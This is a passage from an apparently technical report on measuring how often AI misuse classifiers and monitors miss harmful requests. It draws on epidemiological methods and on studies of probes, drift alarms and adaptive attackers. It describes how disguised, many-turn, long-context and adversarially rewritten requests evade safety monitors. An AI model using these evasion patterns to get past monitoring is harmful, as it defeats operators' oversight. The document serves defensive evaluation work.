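Reusing human labels can cause similar problems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers from two language models. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on one model's biology answers and 1.38 on the other's. A sum of 1 is no better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. An operator that calibrates a judge on conversations with one chat model should therefore check the judge again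 before using it on another model's conversations.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 as a warning sign, because any error in the correction grows as this number approaches zero. But a high value doesn't guarantee a reliable correction when misuse is rare. The judge in the misuse example scores 0.899, yet its corrected estimates are useless for unflagged conversations.

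When misuse is rare, the judge is more useful for narrowing the search. If it picks out 1,008 of the unflagged conversations, people can read them all in about 34 hours at two minutes each. If they label these correctly, they will find 9 of the classifier's 10 misses and estimate a miss rate of 9/99, or 9.1%. But if the judge recognises only 2 of the 10, the same work gives an estimate of 2%. To tell these situations apart, the operator has to know how often the judge overlooks cases the classifier missed, and a random sample of traffic contains too few misses to show this.

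## Detectors that miss the same cases

An operator that runs two detectors on the same traffic can use each one to look for the other's misses, which takes far less work than reading a million benign conversations. It can also combine the detectors to miss fewer cases than either does alone. Both uses depend on how often the two detectors miss the same cases.

Two detectors are conditionally independent if, among true cases, knowing whether one flagged a case says nothing about whether the other did, and likewise among benign conversations. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂ and their miss rates m₁ and m₂, they then both flag s₁s₂ of the true cases and both miss m₁m₂. When the condition fails, Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe the difference with a covariance, c:

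share that both flag = s₁s₂ + c

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + c.

For two detectors that each miss 10% of cases, c can be at most 0.09. At that maximum, they miss exactly the same cases, and the share that both miss is 10% instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

### Why misses overlap

Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of looking for parasites in a stool sample. A badly infected patient has more parasites, so they are easier to see under the microscope. If a second test also works better in severe cases, both tests will tend to miss the mild ones.

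Disguised requests can have the same effect on misuse classifiers. Suppose that 80% of true cases are plain and 20% are disguised, and that detectors A and B each catch 98% of the plain ones and 58% of the disguised ones. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, they both miss 0.80 × 0.02² + 0.20 × 0.42², or 3.6% of all cases. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) shows that with two subgroups, the covariance between two tests depends on the product of their changes in sensitivity from one subgroup to the other. Here the covariance is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.026. If B caught 90% of both kinds, the covariance would be zero because B's sensitivity would not change, however badly A did on disguised requests.

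Detectors built from language models may also share errors because the models resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Using models from different companies helped little, because models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often after allowing for accuracy. The more accurate models agreed on errors most. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

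Neither result gives the covariance for two misuse classifiers. Two classifiers that miss the same case always give the same wrong answer, "benign", so the covariance depends on how often both miss the same case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and misuse detection has no obvious equivalent.

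Kim and colleagues also had language models rank job applicants for up to 20 simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was an error.

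### Detectors in series and in parallel

Detectors work in series if the system acts only when both flag a case, and in parallel if it acts when either does. A series system misses everything that at least one detector misses, and a parallel system misses only what both miss:

miss rate in series = m₁ + m₂ − share that both miss

miss rate in parallel = share that both miss.

For two detectors that each miss 10%, the results are:

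| Arrangement | Same misses | Plain and disguised requests, as above | Independent | No misses in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 10% | 16.4% | 19% | 20% |
| Parallel | 10% | 3.6% | 1% | 0% |

Overlapping misses therefore reduce the miss rate in series and increase it in parallel. An operator that wrongly assumes independence makes a fairly small error in series, but can understate the miss rate tenfold in parallel. The relative error in parallel grows as detectors are added. Four independent detectors with 10% miss rates would miss 0.01% of cases in parallel, while four like A and B would miss 0.6%, nearly all of them disguised requests.

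Dependence between detectors' false alarms weakens a series system, which flags a conversation only when both detectors do. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that when tests tend to be wrong about the same healthy animals, requiring two positive results improves specificity less than expected. When two detectors each flag 1% of benign conversations, a series system flags 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 1% if both flag the same conversations, such as biology coursework.

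OpenAI's two biology monitors for ChatGPT agent worked in series. If the topical classifier's recall of 0.960 and the reasoning monitor's recall of 0.838 applied to the same true cases, and their misses were independent, their joint sensitivity would be 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, a miss rate of 19.6%. If their misses were not independent, the miss rate would lie between 16.2%, if the reasoning monitor also missed everything the topical classifier missed, and 20.2%, if they had no misses in common.

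Even these limits hold only if both recalls apply to the same population of misuse, but the first is for biology conversations in general and the second is for a set of difficult cases. Suppose that for plain weapons requests the topical classifier's recall is 99.9% and the reasoning monitor's is 99%. The system then misses at most 1.1% of those requests. But if users write in code words and the topical classifier recognises only 60% of their requests as biology, the system misses at least 40% of them.

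The correct calculation multiplies the share of misuse cases that the topical classifier passes on by the share of those cases that the reasoning monitor flags. It doesn't assume independence, but the evaluator has to run the same misuse cases through both stages, as OpenAI later did for GPT-6 Astra. The product applies only to a single check. OpenAI ran the pair on user messages, tool calls and the model's final output in every turn, so the system could catch a case at one point after missing it at another. These checks work in parallel, but code words that get past one may well get past the others.

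### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. An operator can apply the same idea to two detectors. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 cases of misuse among A's flags and 80 among B's, with 76 cases in both groups. A caught 76 of the 80 cases that B found, or 95%. If B's cases are typical of all misuse, A's miss rate is about 5%, and the total number of cases is

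90 × 80 / 76 = 94.7.

The detectors found 94 different cases between them, so the estimate implies about one more that neither found. Researchers who study disease reporting use this method to estimate how many cases each reporting system misses. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's version, which reduces bias in small samples: (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where m is the number of cases in both sources. It also gives 94.7 here, and the upper end of its 95% interval is only 97.

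The calculation only requires reviewers to check flagged items, which suits an operator that can't check everything else. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* addresses the same situation in medicine. But the reviewers' confirmations have to be right. If they also wrongly confirmed 4 of B's false alarms, none of which A had flagged, A would seem to have missed 8 of 84 cases, and its estimated miss rate would almost double to 9.5%.

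The more serious problem is misuse that neither detector can catch. Suppose another 56 cases are each spread over so many innocent-looking turns that both detectors always miss them. The true total is then 150, and A's miss rate is 60/150, or 40%. The operator would still have the same 90, 80 and 76 cases, and would still estimate a miss rate of 5%. The confidence interval would not reflect this error, because it allows only for chance. Just 19 such cases would raise A's true miss rate above 20%.

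Weaker dependence causes a smaller error. With the plain and disguised requests above, each detector would catch about 900 of 1,000 true cases, with 836 caught by both. The estimated miss rate would be 7.2%, while the true rate is 10%.

Medical registers often have this kind of positive dependence because the same people report cases to several of them. In *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study from Belgium, the microbiologists who produced one list of cases were also legally required to report to the other. The study warns that this would make the estimated number of cases too low and the reporting system seem more complete than it is. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work for the point that neither independence nor an equal chance of capture for every case can be tested directly.

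A third source allows a partial check. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three lists of breast cancer cases. Two pairs of lists gave estimated totals of 766 and 814, but the third pair, cases found by screening and cases discussed at medical meetings, gave 958. Comparison with the remaining list showed that a case on one of these two lists was less likely than usual to be on the other. This negative dependence made the estimate too high. Merging the two lists and comparing the result with the remaining one gave an estimate of about 803 cases.

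According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, checking the dependence among any number of sources always requires one more source. Even with many sources, the choice of method still matters. A German study of a nerve disease, *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany*, used five sources and a log-linear model, which can include terms for sources that depend on each other. It estimated that 18.9% of cases were missing, while other methods gave estimates from 15.8% to 35.7%. A case that none of the five sources can detect does not appear in any of their overlaps.

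### The Hui-Walter model

Capture-recapture requires reviewers to confirm cases. Latent class models do without confirmation and treat each conversation's true status as an unknown (or "latent") class, which they infer from the pattern of flags. If a share π of conversations is misuse and the detectors' false alarm rates are f₁ and f₂, then under conditional independence

share of all conversations that both flag = π s₁s₂ + (1 − π) f₁f₂.

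Similar equations hold for conversations that only A flags, only B flags, or neither flags. The four shares add up to 1, so only three of the equations are independent, but they contain five unknowns: two sensitivities, two false alarm rates and the prevalence.

Dendukuri and Joseph illustrate the problem using data from 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who were tested for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive in 40 of them and a blood test in 125. These counts are equally consistent with either test being perfect. If the stool examination was perfect, 25% of the refugees were infected; if the blood test was perfect, 77% were infected and the stool examination missed 70% of them.

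Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying both tests in two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three facts but only one unknown, its prevalence, so there are now six of each. The equations then have two solutions, which are identical except that the labels "diseased" and "healthy" are swapped. The researcher chooses between them by assuming that a test is positive more often in the sick than in the healthy.

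Hui and Walter tried the method on two tuberculosis skin tests, Mantoux and Tine, using data on 555 people from a school district study and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The model estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and miss rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients with tuberculosis proved by laboratory culture. They thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests do not fit that description well. The agreement suggests that dependence between the tests did little to distort the estimates in this case.

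The model assumes that prevalence differs between the two populations, that the tests are conditionally independent, and that each test is equally accurate in both populations. An operator could easily satisfy the first assumption, for example by comparing traffic from a consumer app with traffic from business customers. But the case mix would probably differ too, and spectrum effects would then violate the assumption of equal accuracy.

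Suppose that detector A misses 40% of misuse on the app, where misuse is rare and mostly disguised, and 10% among business customers, where it is common and mostly plain. B's sensitivity and both false alarm rates are the same in the two populations. Per million conversations:

| Population | Misuse | Caught by A | A's true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Business customers | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
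| Difference | 900 | 840 | |

The model in effect estimates A's sensitivity from how much A's flags increase when misuse increases. This gives 840/900, or 93.3%, and a miss rate of 6.7%, which is lower than the true rate in either population. If A instead missed 10% of misuse on the app and 40% among business customers, the model would estimate a miss rate of 43%.

In *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009) found the same effect in simulations. When neither test had perfect specificity, the estimated sensitivity was either above both true values or below both. When one test had perfect specificity, the estimate was close to a weighted average of those two values.

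Dependence between the detectors is just as damaging. The model can't distinguish misuse from benign conversations if both detectors flag the two equally rarely, so the 56 invisible cases would distort its estimate as they did the capture-recapture one. The model's fit wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model with six unknowns and six facts can usually fit the data exactly. Shared false alarms also distort the estimate. If each detector flags 1,000 of a million benign conversations, independence implies about one joint false alarm. If a tenth of the false alarms are shared, there are 100, and the model can account for so many joint flags only by treating them as misuse.

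Researchers can check the fit of models with more tests, but not reliably. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of those two by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst cases. Standard checks identified the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the other two tests as dependent 50% to 65% of the time. The model tends to treat the two tests that agree most as accurate, and to attribute their disagreements with the other two to errors in those tests. Larger samples made the results more misleading. The 95% intervals for the dependent tests' sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time overall,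 but only 5% of the time with 5,000 patients.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that the bias is generally small when the feature linking the tests has a moderate effect on them. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated strong correlations, of 0.5 and 0.9, between the dependent tests. Two detectors that both miss a whole class of disguised requests are closer to these strong correlations than to the moderate case.

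### Sources with different blind spots

Adding a third classifier that reads the same text, or a labelling model that misses the same kinds of cases, is unlikely to reveal what the first two classifiers miss. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, follows a useful rule. It does not assume that two antibody tests are independent, because they measure the same biological process, but it does treat them as independent of tests that detect the bacteria themselves.

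For misuse, the best additional sources find cases without relying on how the conversation is worded. Investigators who start from a device seized by police, or from payments linking several accounts, could uncover a request written in code words, but if they start from the classifier's own flags, they would mostly find the same cases again. The Belgian study of Legionnaires' disease similarly rejected a possible third source because it would have depended on the other two. User reports can help if other people encounter the misuse, for example when someone shares a jailbreak in a forum.

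OpenAI looked for jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent by watching social media and other off-platform sources, running a bug bounty that invited researchers to submit universal jailbreaks, and searching its own traffic. The first two methods can reveal kinds of attack that the monitors miss, but the bounty can't be used for capture-recapture because researchers have reason to submit only the attacks that succeed. The classifier would have caught almost none of the submitted cases, so its estimated miss rate would be close to 100%.

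Outside tips show a milder form of this negative dependence. When the classifier blocks an answer, the user has less to share or act on, so people outside are less likely to hear about it. Suppose A catches 900 of 1,000 true cases, and the operator receives tips about 1% of the caught cases and 2% of the missed ones. The operator would then have 9 tips about caught cases and 2 about missed ones, so A's miss rate would appear to be 2/11, or 18%, when it is really 10%. Comparing A with the similar detector B gave 7.2%. An operator confident about the direction of both errors could conclude that the true rate probably lies between 7.2% and 18%. But with only 11 tips, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from 5% to 48% around the 18% estimate.

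## Carrying a miss rate over to real traffic

A measured miss rate describes the test cases at the time of the test. Anyone who applies it to other traffic assumes that something has stayed the same, and the available corrections differ mainly in their assumptions. Machine-learning researchers use the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the test data and the data a system processes in use.

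### Three kinds of change

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a label shift, prevalence changes, but cases and non-cases each look the same as before. In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the chance that a given input is a case stays the same. In the paper's example, pneumonia causes the same symptoms during an epidemic as before, but more people have it, so a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia. This is a label shift, and a doctor who treated it as a covariate shift would underestimate how many coughing patients had pneumonia.

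For a miss rate, the most important change is a third one, a change of case mix:

| Change | What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the miss rate at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Prevalence | What misuse looks like, and what benign traffic looks like | None |
| Covariate shift | How common each type of conversation is | The share of each type that is misuse | Depends on whether the case mix changes too |
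| Change of case mix | The proportions of easy and hard cases among true cases | The sensitivity for each kind of case | Rises or falls with the share of hard cases |

These categories overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the overall distribution of inputs can change only if prevalence changes or the distribution within a class changes. If the operator defines misuse by the text alone, the same conversation always has the same true label, so a change of case mix is also a covariate shift.

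The labels can change too. If an operator broadens its policy, some conversations that used to count as benign will count as misuse, even if users write the same things as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this concept shift and describes it as hard to adapt to in general, because the relationship between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way.

The same traffic can fit two kinds of shift with very different consequences. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations concern toxins, and 50 of these are misuse. Another 50 cases of misuse are about other subjects. The classifier catches 90% of the toxin cases and 60% of the others. In the next 100,000 conversations, the number about toxins doubles:

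| | Before | After a covariate shift | After a label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about toxins | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Misuse among them | 50 | 100 | about 1,070 |
| Misuse on other subjects | 50 | about 50 | about 1,070 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 20% | 25% |

Under a covariate shift, 5% of toxin conversations are still misuse, so the extra conversations add 50 cases. Under a label shift, half of all misuse still concerns toxins, as does slightly less than 1% of benign traffic, so only a huge increase in misuse could double the number of toxin conversations. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish the two shifts from the data alone. In this example, reviewers could distinguish them by reading a few dozen toxin conversations, because 5% would be misuse under a covariate shift and 53% under a label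 shift. If misuse were much rarer, they would have to read far more.

### What label-shift corrections assume

Lipton and colleagues propose a method for estimating prevalence after a label shift. With two classes, it is the same calculation as the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the classifier in place of the labeller.

The method assumes that the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before. A fixed classifier's answer depends only on the input, so under this assumption its answers within each class also have the same distribution, and its miss rate can't have changed. Lipton and colleagues call the assumption strong but reasonable in many situations, including medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. But spectrum bias violates it. The cervical smear, for example, missed a much larger share of diseased women at routine screening than at the referral clinic.

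A label-shift correction takes the miss rate as given, so it can't be used to check it. Suppose reviewers remove all false alarms, and the classifier has the sensitivities used earlier for overt, indirect and many-turn misuse (0.98, 0.80 and 0.40). In one month there are 1,000 true cases in the 80/15/5 mix, and the classifier catches 924 and misses 76. In the next month there are 1,331 true cases in the 30/30/40 mix, and the classifier again catches 924 but misses 407. An operator that assumed a label shift would see the same number of catches, conclude that prevalence had not changed, and keep reporting a miss rate of 7.6% when the true rate was 30.6%.

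### Reweighting by kind

If an evaluator has measured a miss rate for each kind of misuse, the case-mix formula gives the rate for real traffic by weighting each kind's miss rate by its share of real misuse. Counting each test case as v/w cases gives the same result, where v is its kind's share of real misuse and w is that kind's share of the test set. The evaluator needs to know the real case mix and have test cases of every kind that occurs in traffic. The test cases of each kind must also resemble real cases of that kind. This is the label shift assumption applied separately to each kind, and it is more plausible if the kinds are narrow.

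The operator's confirmed flags underrepresent the hard cases, so the mix among them differs from the real case mix. With 1,000 cases in the 30/30/40 mix, the classifier catches 294 overt, 240 indirect and 160 many-turn cases. Using the proportions among these 694 catches as weights gives a miss rate of 21.6%, below the true 30.6%. Dividing each count by the sensitivity for that kind of case recovers the true numbers: 294/0.98 = 300, 240/0.80 = 300 and 160/0.40 = 400.

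This works only if the sensitivities are right. If the classifier catches 20% of real many-turn misuse instead of the 40% measured on test cases, the 160 catches represent 800 cases, and the overall miss rate is about 50%. If it catches no cases of some kind of misuse, dividing catches by sensitivity can't estimate how many there were.

An evaluator could avoid defining kinds by weighting each test case according to how common similar text is in traffic. This is the usual correction for covariate shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a form of it on four open safety classifiers. It trains a simple statistical model to tell reference prompts from new ones, then uses the model's output to weight each reference prompt.

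For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the reference prompts from the new ones perfectly. Every reference prompt then received the minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect. Compressing the prompts' numerical representations to 32 dimensions helped in one set of tests. The method gives each prompt a set of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. For the Llama Guard classifier, compression raised the actual share from 55.5% to 88.5%. But the reference prompts were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the difference between them was not a pure covariate shift.

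Weighting only changes how much each test case counts toward the estimated miss rate. If some real misuse contains text unlike anything in the test set, the evaluator cannot use weighting to estimate how often the classifier misses it.

### Kinds that nobody tested

Suppose a share e of real cases is of a kind that the test set lacks. Write m for the miss rate on the tested kinds, weighted to their real proportions, and u for the unknown miss rate on the untested kind. The overall miss rate is (1 − e)m + eu. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate can lie anywhere between

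(1 − e)m and (1 − e)m + e.

With a measured miss rate of 10%, the limits are:

| Share of real cases of an untested kind | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 5% | 55% |

The width of the range is always e, so testing more cases of the familiar kinds does not narrow it. To guarantee an overall miss rate of at most M, the operator has to know that e is at most (M − m)/(1 − m). If m is 10% and M is 15%, e can be at most about 5.6%.

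By the rule of three, the operator could support that claim with about 54 true cases drawn at random from all real misuse, if every one were of a tested kind. But its confirmed cases are not a random sample. If nobody thought to test a kind of misuse, the classifier probably often misses it and reviewers probably seldom find it, so an estimate of e from confirmed cases will tend to be too low.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

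Kramár and colleagues reported separate miss rates for five kinds of cyberattack request, so their study shows both how far a miss rate carries over and what reweighting does. The table shows which kinds they used to train their probes and which they used in validation, where they set the thresholds. It compares the probe they selected for further experiments with a plain attention probe, an earlier design:

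| Kind of misuse | In training | In validation | Missed by selected probe | Missed by plain attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 8.58% | 9.98% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | 26.25% | 35.91% |
| Long-context attacks | No | No | 3.03% | 87.88% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 2.41% | 2.40% |
| Automated red teaming | No | No | 42.46% | 43.39% |

Short attacks were the only misuse in the validation data, so the threshold reflects how well the probe catches those. At that threshold, the selected probe missed three times as large a share of multi-turn attacks as of short attacks, and five times as large a share of the red-team cases. Training on a kind of misuse did not guarantee that the probe would catch it reliably. The training data included multi-turn attacks, but only 41, compared with 1,928 short attacks.

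If real misuse consisted of 70% short attacks, 20% multi-turn attacks and 10% attacks like the red-team cases, the selected probe's miss rate would be

0.70 × 8.58% + 0.20 × 26.25% + 0.10 × 42.46% = 15.5%.

This miss rate is nearly twice the rate for short attacks and about four times the rate an evaluator would get by pooling all the attacks in the test data. The pooled rate is only about 4% because known jailbreaks make up more than four fifths of the pool and the probe misses few of them. These jailbreaks dominate the pool because the researchers could generate them in large numbers, so their share of it doesn't measure how common they are in real misuse.

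The 70/20/10 mix is invented, and uncertainty about the mix matters more than random error. A 20/30/50 mix would give a miss rate of 30.8%, while random error is about 2 percentage points either way. That error estimate assumes test sets of 431 short, 259 multi-turn and 431 red-team cases. The sizes that Kramár and colleagues list don't all fit their percentages, but these sizes fit most of them.

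Two classifiers with the same miss rate on one kind of attack can also have different miss rates on a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that the researchers used as a classifier, also missed 8.58% of short attacks. But it missed only 13.51% of multi-turn attacks and 20.65% of the red-team cases, so its miss rate in the 70/20/10 mix would be 10.8%. It missed 8.74% of known jailbreaks, so it would do worse than the probe if those were common.

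The long-context results show that neither end of the range for untested kinds is far-fetched. Suppose a developer tested both probes on short attacks alone, and 20% of real misuse consisted of long-context attacks:

| Probe | Miss rate on short attacks | Possible overall range | Actual overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 6.9% to 26.9% | 7.5% |
| Plain attention probe | 10.0% | 8.0% to 28.0% | 25.6% |

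The two probes look much the same in the developer's test, but one is close to the bottom of its range and the other close to the top. The selected probe does better because it scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score, so large amounts of harmless text can't lower the score of a harmful passage. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.34% of the long-context attacks, though its training took 22 times the resources.

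These rates may not hold for real attacks, even within each kind. The multi-turn conversations were synthetic, and a language model wrote the red-team prompts. The researchers checked that the red-team prompts still drew harmful responses, so that harmless rewrites wouldn't count as misses. They didn't check whether real attackers write in the same way. They also singled out this probe after comparing test results, which may make its figures slightly too favourable.

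### Whether an alarm could notice the change

An operator might hope to learn from its traffic when an old miss rate no longer applies. Leong tested monitors that raise an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes. The main one uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from the start of the stream. This statistic is the largest difference between the two samples in the share of scores below any given value.

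The main experiment combined four classifiers, five types of change, two window lengths and 20 random repetitions, for 800 runs. Each stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new type, nearly all harmful. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

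The monitor alarmed in every changed stream, but in the other 106 runs it alarmed too early or also alarmed on the matching unchanged stream. Depending on the classifier, between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams set it off. At those rates, an operator with a million conversations a day would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

In these experiments the stream switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far larger change than an operator would see. Leong also simulated streams in which only some of the later prompts were harmful. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor needed a harmful share of 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time. Two methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, after more than 900 prompts. If misuse is one conversation in 10,000, these shares are 2,000 and 400 times the real one. At that rate, a window of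 100 conversations would contain no misuse 99% of the time.

A change in case mix is hard to detect by counting flags, even over a long period. In the million-conversation example, suppose the mix of the 100 true cases changes from 80/15/5 to 30/30/40. The classifier then catches 69 of them instead of 92, so total flags, including the 1,000 false alarms, fall from 1,092 to 1,069. But the total typically varies by about 33 per million conversations by chance alone. The operator would need about eight million conversations before the drop was twice as large as the typical random variation.

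That calculation also assumes that benign traffic stays the same. A 2.3% increase in false alarms would hide the drop completely, and a change in benign traffic can easily cause a larger increase than that. When Leong gave the monitor benign prompts from several sources, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%, but it would still change with any later shift in what ordinary users write about.

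An alarm based on confirmed misuse would work better, because confirmation removes the false alarms. In the same example, the confirmed cases change from about 78 overt, 12 indirect and 2 many-turn to 29, 24 and 16. Reviewers who sorted their cases by kind would notice the change within one million conversations.

But no monitor of a classifier's scores can detect misuse that the classifier scores as safe. In another experiment, Leong used 22 harmful prompts altered so that one classifier scored them as benign. The monitor of that classifier's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, even though the later part of the stream consisted entirely of such prompts. A second classifier, Llama Guard, gave most of these prompts high scores, and a monitor of its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

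Comparing the two classifiers prompt by prompt did better, flagging 37 of 49 prompts that the first one scored as safe. This benefit comes from using detectors that miss different cases, and it disappears if offenders learn to evade both.

The study is a preprint by one author, who ran a smaller experiment than planned and later corrected many of the figures. Those corrections hardly affect the comparison with real misuse, because the gap between 4% and 0.01% is so large.

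### Offenders who adapt

Misuse differs from most diseases in that detection changes the cases that remain. Suppose 1,000 offenders, in the 80/15/5 mix, each make one attempt a month. The operator bans everyone the classifier flags, nobody returns, and the rest carry on exactly as before:

| Month | Attempts | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 76 | 24 | 32% |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 49% |
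| 4 | 12 | 7 | 56% |

As in the earlier example of account bans, the miss rate rises while the number of misses falls. With repeated bans, the miss rate approaches 60%, the rate for many-turn misuse.

New offenders moderate the effect. If another 1,000 arrive every month in the original mix, the number of each kind levels off when monthly bans equal arrivals, at 800/0.98 = 816 overt, 150/0.80 = 188 indirect and 50/0.40 = 125 many-turn offenders. The classifier then misses 129 of 1,129 attempts, or 11.4%. A test set with the same mix as new arrivals would still give a miss rate of 7.6%.

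Offenders can also change their behaviour. A banned user who opens a new account, for example, has a reason to switch from overt requests to many-turn ones. If people responsible for a tenth of all misuse do this, the miss rate rises by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.02), or 5.8 percentage points.

How well offenders can adapt depends on what they can see and how hard they try. Experiments with automated attackers give mixed results. Leong had a language model rewrite each of 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times and told it the classifier's score after every attempt, but it got only one prompt past the classifier. An attacker with access to the classifier's weights got 47 of 100 prompts past it. Users of a commercial model normally have neither the score nor the weights, though they may notice when the system blocks an answer.

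Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model up to ten turns and told it whether each earlier attempt had got past the monitor and produced a harmful response. Even with this feedback, the attacker did worse than it would have by repeating its first turn independently the same number of times. Automatically optimising the attacker's instructions raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. The researchers state that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The attackers were language models working for a short time, so these results are weak evidence about people who keep trying for months.

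Adaptation could also lower the miss rate. Skilled offenders might move to a model with weaker safeguards, leaving mostly curious people who make overt requests. The operator would then miss a smaller share of the misuse on its own service, but the most dangerous attempts would continue elsewhere. Because adaptation could raise or lower the miss rate, an operator can't correct an old estimate by adding a standard allowance for it.

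### Repeating the test

Running the same test cases every month shows whether the system has changed. This is especially useful for a probe, because an update to the underlying model alters the activations the probe reads. The operator can compare results case by case, and even a few newly missed cases show that something is different. But the cases date from when the test was built, so an unchanged result doesn't show whether offenders have changed.

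Fresh cases can reveal new kinds of misuse, but they make two rounds harder to compare. Suppose a January test gives a miss rate of 8% and a July test, with a newer classifier and newly written cases, gives 16%. The classifier may have become worse, or the cases harder. An operator that kept the old classifier and the old cases can run all four combinations:

| | January cases | July cases |
|---|---|---|
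| January classifier | 8% | 20% |
| July classifier | 6% | 16% |

In this invented example, the new classifier is better on both sets, and the measured miss rate doubled because the July cases are harder to detect. Whether this means real misuse also became harder to detect depends on where the July cases came from. If red-teamers wrote them, they may be harder only because the red-teamers gained experience.

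The measured miss rate can also change by chance between rounds that use fresh cases. With 431 short attacks and an observed miss rate of 8.6%, the Wilson interval runs from 6.3% to 11.6%, so a two-point change between rounds may be due to chance. An operator that tests monthly and investigates any change that would occur by chance 5% of the time has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

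Such tests update only the miss rates for the kinds of misuse they include, however often the operator repeats them. To update the weights, the operator needs new information about real cases, from sources such as random checks of traffic, outside tips or investigations that did not begin with the classifier's flags.
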